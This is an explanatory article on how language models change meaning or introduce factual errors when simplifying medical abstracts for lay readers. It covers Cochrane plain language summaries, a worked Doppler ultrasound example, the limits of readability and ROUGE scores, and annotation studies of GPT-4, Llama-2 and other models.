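# Changed meaning and factual errors when language models simplify medical text for the public

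## How medical text is rewritten for the public

Medical text simplification means rewriting professional medical prose, such as a trial abstract or a hospital discharge summary, so that people without medical training can follow it, while keeping the meaning the same. The original text is called the source, and the rewritten version is a plain language summary. Language models now produce these summaries quickly and in fluent English, but the fluency can hide meaning drift, where a sentence still reads naturally but its claim has changed.

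People who look up a health question online often land on research articles that they cannot follow. Sites for patients, such as MedlinePlus from the US National Library of Medicine, do not cover every situation or keep up with every new finding. Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman (2023), in *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts*, argue for automating the work because experts cannot write a plain version of every article for every query. Patients' own records can also be hard to follow. For radiology reports alone, Alabed, Anderson and Maiter (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled the judgements of patients, the public and clinicians from existing studies.

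### Cochrane reviews as the standard case

Most research on the subject relies on one collection of human-written examples from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. In a systematic review, a team searches for all the studies on a health care question, appraises them and combines their results. Researchers define the question by four elements, known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. In a review of milk feeds for newborns, for instance, the population is infants with very low birth weight, the intervention is a high volume of milk, the comparator is the standard volume, and the outcomes include weight gain and bowel disease.

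Every Cochrane review has a technical abstract and a plain language summary. In *Chapter III* of the Cochrane Handbook, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) expect people to read the summary on its own, so its overall messages must agree with the conclusions of the full review. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) sets a length of 400 to 850 words and suggests a reading age of about 11 for a British audience. Writers leave out confidence intervals and explain technical terms, and they must not recommend for or against a treatment.

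The same guidance matches wording to the certainty of the evidence. When reviewers have high certainty, the writer may state that a treatment "reduces" an outcome. The wording becomes "probably reduces" for moderate certainty and "may reduce" for low certainty. For very low certainty, the writer says that the effect is unclear. "Probably" is therefore a formal grade in a Cochrane summary, though a reader could mistake it for a habit of style, and an editor or model that deletes it presents moderate-certainty evidence as high-certainty.

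The plain summary of the review of milk feeds is a good example of human rewriting, since it leaves out the numbers but keeps the uncertainty in everyday words. The abstract reports that infants on high volumes gained 6.20 grams more per kilogram per day (95% confidence interval 2.71 to 9.69). It also reports no increase in feeding intolerance or bowel disease, though with wide confidence intervals. The plain summary says that these infants gain weight more quickly and that the review found no evidence of feeding or gut problems, "but this finding is not certain".

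Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021) use this pair as their example in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*. They note that review authors write the plain summary from the full review, not the abstract, so the summary sometimes contains information that the abstract lacks. Researchers still pair the two texts because they need thousands of examples and no better source of that size existed. The mismatch matters whenever someone trains a model on these pairs or uses them to judge what counts as an addition.

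Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain language summaries through AI-assisted platforms, and that many never open the original. A model may therefore be rewriting text that someone has already simplified. Cochrane classes plain language summaries as high-risk content in its guidance on AI-assisted translation, where an inaccuracy could mislead readers.

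### Simplifying, summarising and copying

Simplification puts a text into plainer language but keeps its content, so the result may be as long as the source or longer. Summarisation keeps only the main points. Leaving out detail is therefore a fault in a pure simplification but often the purpose of a summary. A Cochrane summary both simplifies and summarises.

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in simplifying biomedical abstracts. Teams had to rewrite abstracts sentence by sentence, so that a reader could trace each plain sentence back to its source. The organisers also classified the ways to handle a difficult term. A writer can replace it with a more common one ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explain it, generalise it ("lab test" for a named assay), give an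 example, or omit it. Each of these can introduce errors. For instance, a generalisation may hide an important distinction, and an example may not fit the patients in the study.

Software can simplify medical text with an extractive model, which copies whole sentences from the source, or an abstractive model, which writes new ones. Copying preserves the wording but does little to make the text easier for lay readers. In *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2020) tested an idealised extractive method on Cochrane abstracts, letting it consult the human summary while choosing sentences. Its output had a reading level of grade 14.9, compared with 14.7 for the abstracts. Plain language for patients therefore requires an abstractive model, which can write statements that the source does not support.

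### How a model writes the plain version

Much of the early work used BART, a model built at Facebook (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, *BART*, 2019). BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, which means it takes in one text and produces another. Its encoder converts each word of the input into a list of numbers that represents the word in the context of the words on both sides. Its decoder then produces the output from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the tokens it has already produced.

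The model learns in two stages. In pre-training, the Facebook team took 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, replaced stretches of words with blanks, shuffled the sentences, and trained BART to restore the original. A single blank could stand for several words or none, so BART also had to predict how many words were missing. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of texts for one job. Guo and colleagues used 5,195 Cochrane pairs, with the abstract as the input and the human-written summary as the reference, which is the text the model should learn to produce. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the words of the references.

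Given a new abstract, the fine-tuned model imitates the style of those references. In one output it added a short explanation in brackets after the term "randomised controlled trials", which Guo and colleagues attribute to similar examples in the training data. Models can also learn less helpful patterns. BART models that Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned on Cochrane text tended to delete difficult material where a human would have paraphrased or explained it. Their system also chose each token partly by chance from the more likely candidates, so the same abstract could produce different summaries.

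A prompted large language model does not need such a collection of pairs. The user puts the source and an instruction in one text, and the model continues that text, again token by token. The style comes from the model's general training and from the prompt. *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, a feasibility study with Anthropic's Claude 2, refined a prompt that specified reading level, length, structure and active voice. The 2024 PLABA competition included both kinds of system. Ondov and colleagues list entries including a BART model trained on Cochrane summaries, a Llama model from Meta run on default settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which one team set to prompt itself repeatedly until the output was satisfactory.

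Neither method, in its basic form, checks the finished text against the source. Training rewards probable wording, and a sentence about a disease can be probable even if the abstract does not support it.

### Faithfulness, factuality and useful additions

A plain version can be right or wrong in two senses. Faithfulness is agreement with the source. Factuality is agreement with what is medically true, whether or not the source contains it. Suppose, as an invented case, that a poor-quality source states: "Antibiotics shorten the common cold." Consider this pair of plain versions:

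- "Antibiotics help you get over a cold faster."
- "Antibiotics do not help you get over a cold."

The upper sentence matches its source but is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. The lower sentence contradicts its source, although it is true.

Evaluators have to choose whether to check a simplified text against its source or against general medical opinion. Ondov and colleagues told their judges to use only the source abstract, partly to preserve the findings of individual studies and partly because medical consensus can itself be a matter of judgement. That seems the right choice for a tool that reports research, but it means a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the research is correct.

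Additions are harder to judge. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in the source. They had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries; over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those rates come from news summaries by models from 2020, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The paper's argument that an addition is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary is more relevant today.

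The case for adding information is even stronger in medicine, because lay readers may need definitions that specialists do not. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, treat inserted information as useful when it explains jargon and as an error when it is irrelevant or false. You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, measured how much human writers add. Annotators with biomedical degrees labelled 44% of the 2,740 sentences in 200 human-written summaries, mostly from Cochrane, as explanations that go beyond simplifying the abstract. They could not match 66% of those explanations to anything in the abstract. An evaluator who counted every unmatched sentence as an error would therefore reject about 29% of the sentences in these expert-written summaries.

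The figure is uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations, and because You and Guo had picked the most readable summaries, which may contain more explanations than usual. Many of the explanations concern methods or results, and some of these presumably come from the full review behind the abstract. Even so, someone should check an unsupported addition against medical knowledge before judging whether it is an error or a help.

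### The parts of a medical claim

Dividing a claim into parts makes it easier to identify what a simplified version has changed. For example, an invented source might say, "In women over 60, poor sleep may be associated with a higher risk of falls." A faithful plain version would be, "Women over 60 who sleep badly may have more falls." The claim has five parts, and each can change independently: the subject (poor sleep), the relation (association), the outcome (falls), the degree of certainty ("may") and the scope (women over 60).

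| Part | Plain version in which this part has drifted |
|---|---|
| Subject | Women over 60 who take sleeping pills may have more falls. |
| Relation | Sleeping badly may make women over 60 fall more often. |
| Outcome | Women over 60 who sleep badly may break more bones. |
| Certainty | Women over 60 who sleep badly have more falls. |
| Scope | People who sleep badly may have more falls. |

All five sentences are easy to read and would fit in a leaflet, and some might be true. The sentence about sleeping pills shows the kind of change Guo and colleagues noticed when their model turned a statement about blood flow in the fetus into one about the ultrasound scan.

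PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome) covers some of these parts of a claim. In a claim about treatment, the intervention and comparator together form the subject, the outcome is still called the outcome, and the population is part of the scope. If "drug A lowered blood pressure more than drug B" becomes "drug A lowered blood pressure", the comparator is lost, and the reader can no longer tell that the trial compared two drugs. PICO leaves out relation and certainty, so a checker who looks only at its four elements could approve a sentence that turns an association into a cause.

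People also change the meaning of findings when they report them. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired 800 findings from research papers with reports of them in science news and tweets, and had annotators label causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In one pair, the report turned a finding about fathers and adolescents into one about parents and kids, and a correlation into a possible cause. Overall, 49% of the reports were more general than the paper. By the annotators' labels, the causal relation changed in 54% of pairs, but they often disagreed with one another, so some of those changes are probably noise. A narrower and more worrying change, from a correlation or no relation in the paper to causation in the report, appeared in 14.2% of news pairs and 12.4% of tweet pairs.

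### What a readability score measures

The usual evidence that a text has become plainer is a readability score. The most common one comes from a report for the US Navy, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, and estimates the American school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "This pill lowers your blood pressure" has six words and eight syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × (8 ÷ 6) − 15.59, or about 2.5. A child of eight could read it. If a model wrongly changed "lowers" to "raises", the grade would stay the same, because the formula does not take into account what the words mean. Attal and colleagues note that the score does not measure whether content has survived in their own data, and they use other measures, such as ROUGE, which counts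 the words that an output shares with a reference.

The score is a rough guide even to difficulty. Devaraj and colleagues found an average grade of 14.4 for Cochrane abstracts and 12.9 for the plain summaries, which predate the 2022 guidance suggesting a reading age of 11. The gap was only a year and a half, and both texts were at or near college level. Yet a simple classifier that used only word frequencies told them apart with 92.7% accuracy. Percentages, "CI" (for confidence interval) and "bias" marked the abstracts, and words such as "people" marked the summaries. Much of the difference is in the summaries' vocabulary and missing statistics, which a score based on word and syllable counts barely measures.

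## A worked example: an altered claim about fetal ultrasound

Guo and colleagues' study of Cochrane abstracts includes an example of changed meaning that neither readability scores nor ROUGE could reveal. The source sentence linked abnormal blood flow in a fetus to a poor prognosis. One of their models instead wrote that the purpose of a review was to find out whether ultrasound scans help babies. The new sentence is fluent but leaves out that abnormal blood flow is a warning sign.

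### Data, models and scores

The team collected 7,805 pairs of abstracts and plain language summaries from Cochrane reviews available up to 29 March 2020. They kept only pairs with an abstract of 300 to 1,000 words and a summary of 100 to 700 words. That left 5,195 pairs for training, 500 for validation (checking a model while developers are still adjusting it) and 1,000 for the final test. The abstracts averaged a little over 700 words, and the summaries were about half as long.

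Guo and colleagues read the pairs and identified five changes that human writers often make: removing detail, explaining the background, defining jargon, turning titles into questions and breaking up complicated sentences. The ultrasound sentence is their example of the last change.

The team compared seven methods. "Oracle extractive" is the idealised copying method that consults the human summary, and "BERT extractive" is a model that learned to pick sentences without that help. The pointer-generator is an older abstractive model that can either copy a word from the source or choose one from a fixed vocabulary. The other four methods are versions of BART. All four had the same fine-tuning on Cochrane pairs, but three had extra training beforehand:

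- BART+CNN/DM trained on about 287,000 news articles with summaries.
- BART+PubMed repeated BART's pre-training exercise on 300,000 biomedical abstracts.
- BART+CNN/DM+PubMed trained on the news articles and then on the biomedical abstracts.

Guo and colleagues scored each method on the 1,000 test abstracts. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. A higher ROUGE-L score is better, and a lower score on any of the three readability measures means the text is easier to read.

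| Method | ROUGE-L | Flesch-Kincaid | Gunning fog | Coleman-Liau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle extractive | 49.56 | 14.85 | 13.45 | 16.13 |
| BERT extractive | 24.59 | 13.44 | 13.26 | 14.40 |
| Pointer-generator | 35.81 | 16.36 | 15.86 | 15.90 |
| BART | 49.75 | 13.59 | 14.16 | 14.45 |
| BART+CNN/DM | 49.70 | 13.73 | 14.33 | 14.60 |
| BART+PubMed | 49.97 | 13.30 | 13.80 | 14.28 |
| BART+CNN/DM+PubMed | 50.24 | 13.60 | 14.11 | 14.41 |

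BART scored far higher than the other two methods that could work without the human summary, but the extra training made little difference. The 95% interval for each BART model's ROUGE-L extends about half a point either side, so the intervals overlap and the four models' ranking could be due to chance.

### Four versions of one sentence

The source sentence opens the abstract of a Cochrane review, *Fetal and umbilical Doppler ultrasound in high-risk pregnancies* by Alfirevic, Stampalija and Dowswell (2017). Doppler ultrasound uses changes in the frequency of reflected sound to measure how blood moves through a vessel, such as the umbilical artery. When the placenta works poorly, the pattern of flow changes. Doppler measurements in the umbilical artery begin to rise once roughly 60% to 70% of the placenta's blood vessels have stopped working, and a larger share of the fetus's blood then tends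 to go to the brain and heart. An abnormal pattern is therefore a sign that the baby may be in danger.

Guo and colleagues printed the source next to the human version and the outputs of their two best models. The table below breaks down the four versions by each part of the claim.

| Part | Source | Human version | BART+CNN/DM+PubMed | BART+PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Abnormal blood flow patterns in fetal circulation" | "changes in the pattern of blood flow" | "Abnormal blood flow patterns in the blood vessels of the unborn baby" | "using Doppler ultrasonography" |
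| Relation | "indicate" | "identify" | "indicate" | "improve" |
| Outcome | "poor fetal prognosis" | "babies who have problems" | "poor outcomes for the baby" | "outcomes for babies" |
| Certainty | "may" | "may" | "may" | an open question |
| Role of ultrasound | detects the patterns | detects the changes | absent | the thing under study |

The BART+PubMed output reads, "The aim of the review was to find out if using Doppler ultrasonography ...". This only states a research question. It doesn't claim that ultrasound improves outcomes or that it indicates a poor prognosis. The output also no longer mentions blood flow or its link with a poor prognosis.

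BART+CNN/DM+PubMed kept that link. Its output uses easier words but has the same subject as the source, the same "may" and almost the same outcome for the baby. It leaves out ultrasound, so a reader would not learn how doctors find the abnormal flow.

The human version is further from the source than this output. Its opening sentence makes ultrasound the subject, but the next sentence preserves the claim by returning to the blood flow: "These changes may identify babies who have problems." Shifting the subject to the scan therefore doesn't destroy the claim by itself. The second sentence still changes the outcome slightly, since a prognosis concerns what will happen to a baby and "have problems" describes its present state. The surrounding text helps, because in the full plain language summary, Cochrane's *Doppler ultrasound of fetal vessels in pregnancies at increased risk of complications*,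 the writers had just explained that babies who grow poorly are more likely to become ill or die.

On other reviews, BART+CNN/DM+PubMed was not always the more faithful of the two models. In a review of probiotics, an analysis "suggests" a 60% lower risk of a type of diarrhoea. BART+CNN/DM+PubMed changed this to "We found that probiotics reduce the risk" and left the grade of the evidence as an unexplained code in brackets. BART+PubMed kept "suggests" and spelled out the code as "moderate quality evidence". However, the title of a review of bowel cancer surgery compared removing the main tumour with leaving it in place, and BART+PubMed's version mentioned only removal.

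### A warning sign and the benefit of a test

A test can detect a sign that predicts a bad outcome and still not benefit patients. Its benefit depends on what doctors do with the result and on how often the result is a false positive. Alfirevic and colleagues warn, right after their sentence about prognosis, that a false positive scan could lead to harm from unnecessary treatment, including early delivery.

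Doctors could agree that abnormal flow is a bad sign and still be unsure when to deliver the baby. Alfirevic and colleagues describe an earlier trial that compared immediate delivery with a delay of about four days for babies who were growing poorly. The delay may have led to more stillbirths, but immediate delivery did not reduce the total number of deaths around birth. At two years, children in the immediate delivery group showed a trend towards more neurological disability.

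The review was about whether using the scan helps. Its 19 trials involved 10,667 women with high-risk pregnancies. Deaths around birth fell from 1.7% without umbilical artery Doppler to 1.2% with it (risk ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98), and the reviewers graded this evidence as moderate. The research question in the BART+PubMed output is therefore real, and the review answers it. But a pregnant woman who has just had an abnormal scan wants to know what the result may mean for her baby.

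### How much the example can show

Guo and colleagues say that BART+PubMed "changed the meaning of the original sentence". Whether it did depends on which source sentence the output should match. In the "Objectives" sentence, also in the abstract, Alfirevic and colleagues say they aimed to assess the effects of Doppler ultrasound in high-risk pregnancies. The BART+PubMed output looks much more like a plain version of that sentence than a failed version of the one about prognosis. Its opening also closely resembles one that Cochrane (2017) suggested to its writers, so the model may have learned a stock phrase from its references.

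On this reading, the model's main error was to leave out the statement about blood flow and go straight to the aim of the review. The output also broadens the scope of the "Objectives" sentence, replacing "high-risk pregnancies" with "pregnancy". This matters because Alfirevic and colleagues mention that a separate Cochrane review raised doubts about the benefit of Doppler screening in all pregnancies.

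The claim about blood flow may have appeared elsewhere in the same summary. Guo and colleagues printed only excerpts, and their settings made every summary much longer than one sentence. Guo (2024) reprinted the example in *Making Health Knowledge Accessible Through Personalized Language Processing*, with the outputs still shortened. The example shows that a fluent sentence can replace a medical claim, but it doesn't show whether the whole summary lost the claim or how often this happens. The models are also very old now, although Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, still found unsupported claims to be the main fault in trial summaries by three newer models.

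### Why the scores did not reveal the change

BART+PubMed and BART+CNN/DM+PubMed scored nearly the same on ROUGE-L, at 49.97 and 50.24. BART+PubMed had the best result of the four BART models on all three readability scores. A developer with only these scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and one who cared most about plain language would have chosen BART+PubMed.

The ultrasound sentences show why ROUGE-L is a poor test of meaning. For two short texts, the score on a scale of 0 to 100 is:

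score = 100 × 2L ÷ (m + n)

L is the number of words in the longest shared series, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The human version has 22 words. The BART+CNN/DM+PubMed sentence has 19, and its longest series shared with the human version has five ("in", "the", "of", "the", "may"), which gives 100 × 10 ÷ 41, or about 24. The BART+PubMed sentence has 28 words, and its longest shared series has six ("Doppler", "ultrasound", "of", "the", "baby's", "babies"), which gives 100 × 12 ÷ 50, or 24.

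The two sentences get the same score, although only one kept the claim. BART+PubMed got credit for naming the scan, as the human writer did, while BART+CNN/DM+PubMed got none for "poor outcomes" because the human writer used different words. This calculation counts words exactly as they appear. Software that treats "baby" and "babies" as the same word would score the faithful sentence somewhat higher, but it still would not check what either sentence claims.

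The readability averages don't show how readable an individual sentence is either. BART+PubMed had the best average readability, but its sentence here is the harder one to read. It has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 15, roughly the same as the source sentence, compared with about 10 for the BART+CNN/DM+PubMed sentence. BART+PubMed's better average came from the other text in the 1,000 summaries.

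Guo and colleagues themselves call ROUGE impractical for judging plain language summaries and note that a low readability score does not mean people will understand a text. They consider human evaluation the most robust method and carried out a small one.

### What the lay readers rated

Eight people took part, with an average age of 23.5. All had more than 12 years of education, and none had medical training or advanced courses in biology. The team picked two abstracts at random from the test set, and each person compared each abstract with a summary of it. The summary was either the human version or the output of BART+CNN/DM+PubMed, and the raters did not know which. They rated it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on four questions.

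| Summary | Grammar | Meaning preservation | Easier to understand than the source | Correctness of key information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract A, human | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Abstract A, model | 4.50 | 4.75 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Abstract B, human | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| Abstract B, model | 4.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

Guo and colleagues write that the model's summaries received "comparable or even higher scores for all the four aspects". That wording obscures the model's lower understandability scores, which were below the human writer's on both abstracts. Understandability is the purpose of a plain language summary, so this exception deserved more attention. For abstract B, both versions scored below the middle of the scale.

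However, the gap is only a quarter of a point and could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues describe two evaluators for each pair of texts, but an average such as 4.25 requires at least four whole-number marks. If there were four, a one-point change to one mark would close the gap. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) later tested understanding more directly by asking readers questions about the content.

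For "meaning preservation", raters judged whether the summary provided all the useful information that they thought important in the source. A summary can do this and still alter a claim, so the high marks don't show that the meaning was unchanged. The question also favours a model that stays close to the abstract over a human writer who works from the full review and leaves out detail on purpose.

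The question about correctness comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and the model matched or beat the human writer on it. But the study deliberately used raters with no training in reading the technical abstracts they had to check the summaries against. Someone who does not know what "fetal prognosis" means may not notice that a summary leaves it out. The raters' agreement (a Kendall coefficient of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) doesn't solve this problem, because people who lack the same knowledge can miss the same error. No one rated BART+PubMed's summaries, so the evidence that it left out the claim about blood flow comes from Guo and colleagues' own reading.

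## Errors that annotators find in simplified trial reports

Lay raters can miss errors in a plain version, so researchers have turned to trained annotators. An annotator compares the plain version with the source, marks each change in content and grades how serious it is. With enough of these marks, researchers can see how common each kind of error is, which they can't learn from a single example like the ultrasound sentence.

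### Insertion, deletion and substitution

Devaraj and colleagues' 2022 paper on factuality divides changes of content into three categories. An insertion adds information that the source lacks, a deletion removes information, and a substitution alters it, such as by changing the number of cats in a shelter from 100 to 200. Annotators grade every text in each category: 0 for a trivial change or none, 1 for a real change that keeps the main idea, and 2 for a change that loses the main idea. They give gibberish a separate label.

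Some of Devaraj and colleagues' examples come from a BART model fine-tuned on Cochrane text. One source sentence reported "no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates", and the model wrote that there was "not enough evidence to determine" whether an important difference existed. A patient choosing between two operations would learn from the source that the risks looked the same, but would learn from the simplified version that nobody knows whether they differ. The simplified version might be more careful, since a small trial can miss a real difference, but the abstract does not include that caution. Devaraj and colleagues call this change an insertion in their paper's main text and a substitution in an appendix, so even the people who designed the categories found them hard to tell apart.

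According to another source sentence, all the studies "were associated with methodological limitations". The model wrote that they "were of poor quality and had limitations in the way they were conducted". The part about limitations is a good plain version, but "poor quality" is a judgment that the source did not make. Most trials have some limitation, and reviewers may still trust their results. Annotators gave both examples the most severe grade.

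The model also deleted important details. One source described 1,300 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the simplified sentence mentioned the 1,300 patients and left out the disease.

One linguistics student, who was also an author of the paper, found these examples by checking ten paragraphs. Three had at least one error of the most severe grade, and all ten had lost some important information. Ten paragraphs are too few to estimate an error rate.

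The paper's main counts come from Wikipedia and news articles, not medical texts. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test graded each pair of sentences, and they found errors in both human references and model outputs. In the simplest versions of news articles, which professional editors had written, 42.9% of sentences had a deletion that lost the main idea and 11.1% had an insertion that did so. For Wikipedia, the figures were 3.5% and 0.3%. The news figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the editors rewrote whole articles and could move a fact to a neighbouring sentence, where a comparison of single sentences would miss it.

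Severe substitutions affected fewer than 1% of the human-written references. They were far more common in some models' outputs, affecting 15.9% of the news outputs from an older model called Dress. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that models probably learn deletion from their training texts but introduce substitutions themselves. Their results for T5, a pre-trained model from Google, fit this explanation less well. T5 made no severe substitutions on either set of texts, though 26.9% of its news outputs had a severe deletion.

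### FactPICO's ratings of three models

A general scheme like this one does not check whether a summary describes the right patients or the right comparison. In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme specifically for randomised trials. They sampled 115 trial abstracts from the medical database PubMed, leaving out any that had a human-written plain summary there, because the models might have seen it in training. OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford University, each simplified every abstract, which gave 345 summaries.

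Two fifth-year medical students rated how well the summaries conveyed the population, intervention, comparator and outcome. They gave a 4 for an accurate description, a 3 for a vague or slightly inaccurate one, a 2 for one that had a severe inaccuracy or lacked a critical detail, and a 1 if the element was missing. They rated the trial's findings on a similar scale. They also highlighted everything the model had added, judged whether it was factual and wrote down their reasons.

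| Measure | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (1 to 4) | 3.30 | 3.12 | 2.71 |
| Intervention (1 to 4) | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Comparator (1 to 4) | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Outcome (1 to 4) | 3.77 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Findings (1 to 4) | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| Number of non-factual additions | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Summaries with at least one non-factual addition | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
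| School grades easier than the abstract | −0.61 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| ROUGE-L overlap with the abstract (0 to 100) | 47.9 | 14.6 | 13.6 |

All three models described the treatment and the outcome better than they described the participants and the comparator. The averages don't show how the errors were spread. GPT-4's average of 3.20 for the comparator could come from many slightly vague descriptions or from a few summaries with no comparator, and a missing comparator is much worse for the reader.

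The percentages for non-factual additions are shares of summaries, as defined under the paper's table. GPT-4's 31.3% matches 36 of the 115 summaries. One sentence in the paper describes the 31.3% as a share of all additions, but that cannot be right, because GPT-4 made 53 non-factual additions and 53 is not 31.3% of any whole number.

Joseph and colleagues see a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality. Alpaca was rated best on every element, but it mostly deleted parts of the abstract and copied the rest, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased the text and made it almost three school grades easier, but they introduced many more errors than Alpaca.

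The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to write for a fifth grader, a child of about ten, while Alpaca had to make the text easier for non-native speakers of English. The trade-off is also not fixed, since a better model can preserve more of the trial at the same reading level. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified by nearly the same amount, but GPT-4 had higher ratings on every element, with a gap of half a point for the comparator.

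### A missing comparator and an aim that became a finding

One trial in the set examined whether people eat more folate, a vitamin, after learning their test result for a gene linked to heart problems. Participants received either general advice on healthy eating, which served as the comparison, or one of several levels of personal advice. One of these levels included the gene test result.

According to GPT-4's summary, the participants were told whether they had the risk gene, and those who had it ate no more folate than those without it. Its conclusion was: "So, knowing if they have the risk gene didn't make people eat healthier."

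GPT-4's description of the trial leaves out the people who received only general advice. Everyone in it knows their test result, so there is no comparison group of people who don't. Comparing people who have the gene with people who lack it cannot show whether knowing the result made a difference, so the conclusion does not follow. GPT-4 also broadens the outcome from folate intake to healthy eating in general. Joseph and colleagues write that the omissions make the actual result impossible to understand. A lay reader would probably not notice them, because the description seems complete and is easy to follow.

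Llama-2 made a different kind of error when it stated a study's research question as a fact. According to the abstract, the researchers wanted to find out whether raloxifene, a drug that affects bone, protects diabetes-prone rats from the bone weakness that diabetes causes. Llama-2 wrote, "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones."

The simplified summary presents the study's aim as a finding. The medical student objected that the abstract only states an aim to test whether the drug works. The summary also doesn't mention that the study used rats, which is at least as serious for a person with diabetes who reads it and wonders whether to ask for the drug. In the ultrasound example, by contrast, a research question replaced a statement about a warning sign.

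The students' label "non-factual" covers more than false statements. When GPT-4 simplified a report of a trial comparing two injections for knee arthritis, it added that if "granny or grandpa" is in pain, a morphine injection could help them better. The student who marked this called it bad advice, even though the information was "technically true". So some of the 53 GPT-4 additions labeled non-factual may be bad advice rather than false. Other additions were accurate and useful. GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth".

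Joseph and colleagues also had the students mark statements that contradicted the abstract. The students found at least one in 8.7% of Alpaca's summaries, 10.4% of GPT-4's and 25.2% of Llama-2's. These percentages are rough because the students often disagreed about what counted as a contradiction. In a trial of surgery for a blocked kidney, patients needed an average of 107 milligrams of a painkiller after keyhole surgery, compared with 682 milligrams after open surgery. Llama-2 wrote that keyhole surgery "needs more medicine to help with pain". It also wrote that 80 people received melatonin in a trial where half of them received a placebo.

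### What simplified abstracts leave out

Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *INFOLOSSQA*, recorded each loss of information as a question that the simplified text leaves open, with an answer from the abstract. These records identify what is missing, which a rating of 3 for a vague description does not. GPT-4 simplified 104 trial abstracts, and two annotators with training in linguistics worked separately on each one. They looked for missing information that would matter to an imagined patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. They wrote 1,000 question-answer pairs, or about five per annotator for each abstract.

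Of the losses, 25.9% were deletions and 74.1% were oversimplifications, where the text still mentions something but too vaguely to convey what the source meant. In one study, people exercised by turning a crank with their arms while a device stimulated their legs. The abstract reported that this improved the function of the main artery in the arm more than the same exercise without the stimulation. GPT-4 wrote that it "can improve arm function". A patient would take this to mean a stronger or more mobile arm, but the researchers had measured how far the artery widened. A checker who looked only for missing topics would accept the sentence, because it still mentions the exercise, the arm and an improvement.

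GPT-4 lost all this information without making the texts much shorter. The simplified versions averaged 271 words and punctuation marks, compared with 312 for the abstracts. Simpler phrasing and explanations took up some of the space.

The methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the losses and the conclusions for only 3.5%. The lost details often concerned how the researchers had measured something, what kind of surgery the patients had, and how many people were in each group. Many patients can do without these details, though the number of people in a trial affects how much weight its result deserves.

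Deletions were more likely than oversimplifications to involve results. Questions about consequences, including experimental results, made up 13.5% of the questions about deletions (about 35 deletions) but 3.0% of those about oversimplifications (about 22 oversimplifications). These figures are approximate because GPT-4 sorted the questions into types.

An earlier study of GPT-3, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023), had more favourable results. It used 100 trials published after the model's release, so none could have been in its training data. GPT-3 wrote a technical summary and a plain one for each abstract. Three annotators with medical training checked every summary for errors and omissions in the population, intervention, outcome and main results.

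The annotators found that most mistakes were minor and that omissions were more common than errors. Trienes and colleagues reported errors in under 10% of summaries. The annotators also recorded why they marked parts of plain summaries as too vague, noting a missing comparator in two summaries and missing outcomes in three.

Shaib and colleagues report fewer omissions in the plain summaries than in the technical ones, but part of the gap may come from differences in the annotation forms. Annotators marked the number of participants as missing 41 times in technical summaries, but the form for plain summaries did not offer that option. The paper's main text reports slightly more errors in the plain summaries than in the technical ones, while an appendix reports fewer.

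These studies do not show that GPT-4 was less accurate than GPT-3. Joseph and colleagues had their students highlight and judge every addition, which uncovers problems that a general question about errors can miss. GPT-3 also copied a lot, which keeps the error rate low. In more than 70% of its summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences were close to sentences in the source.

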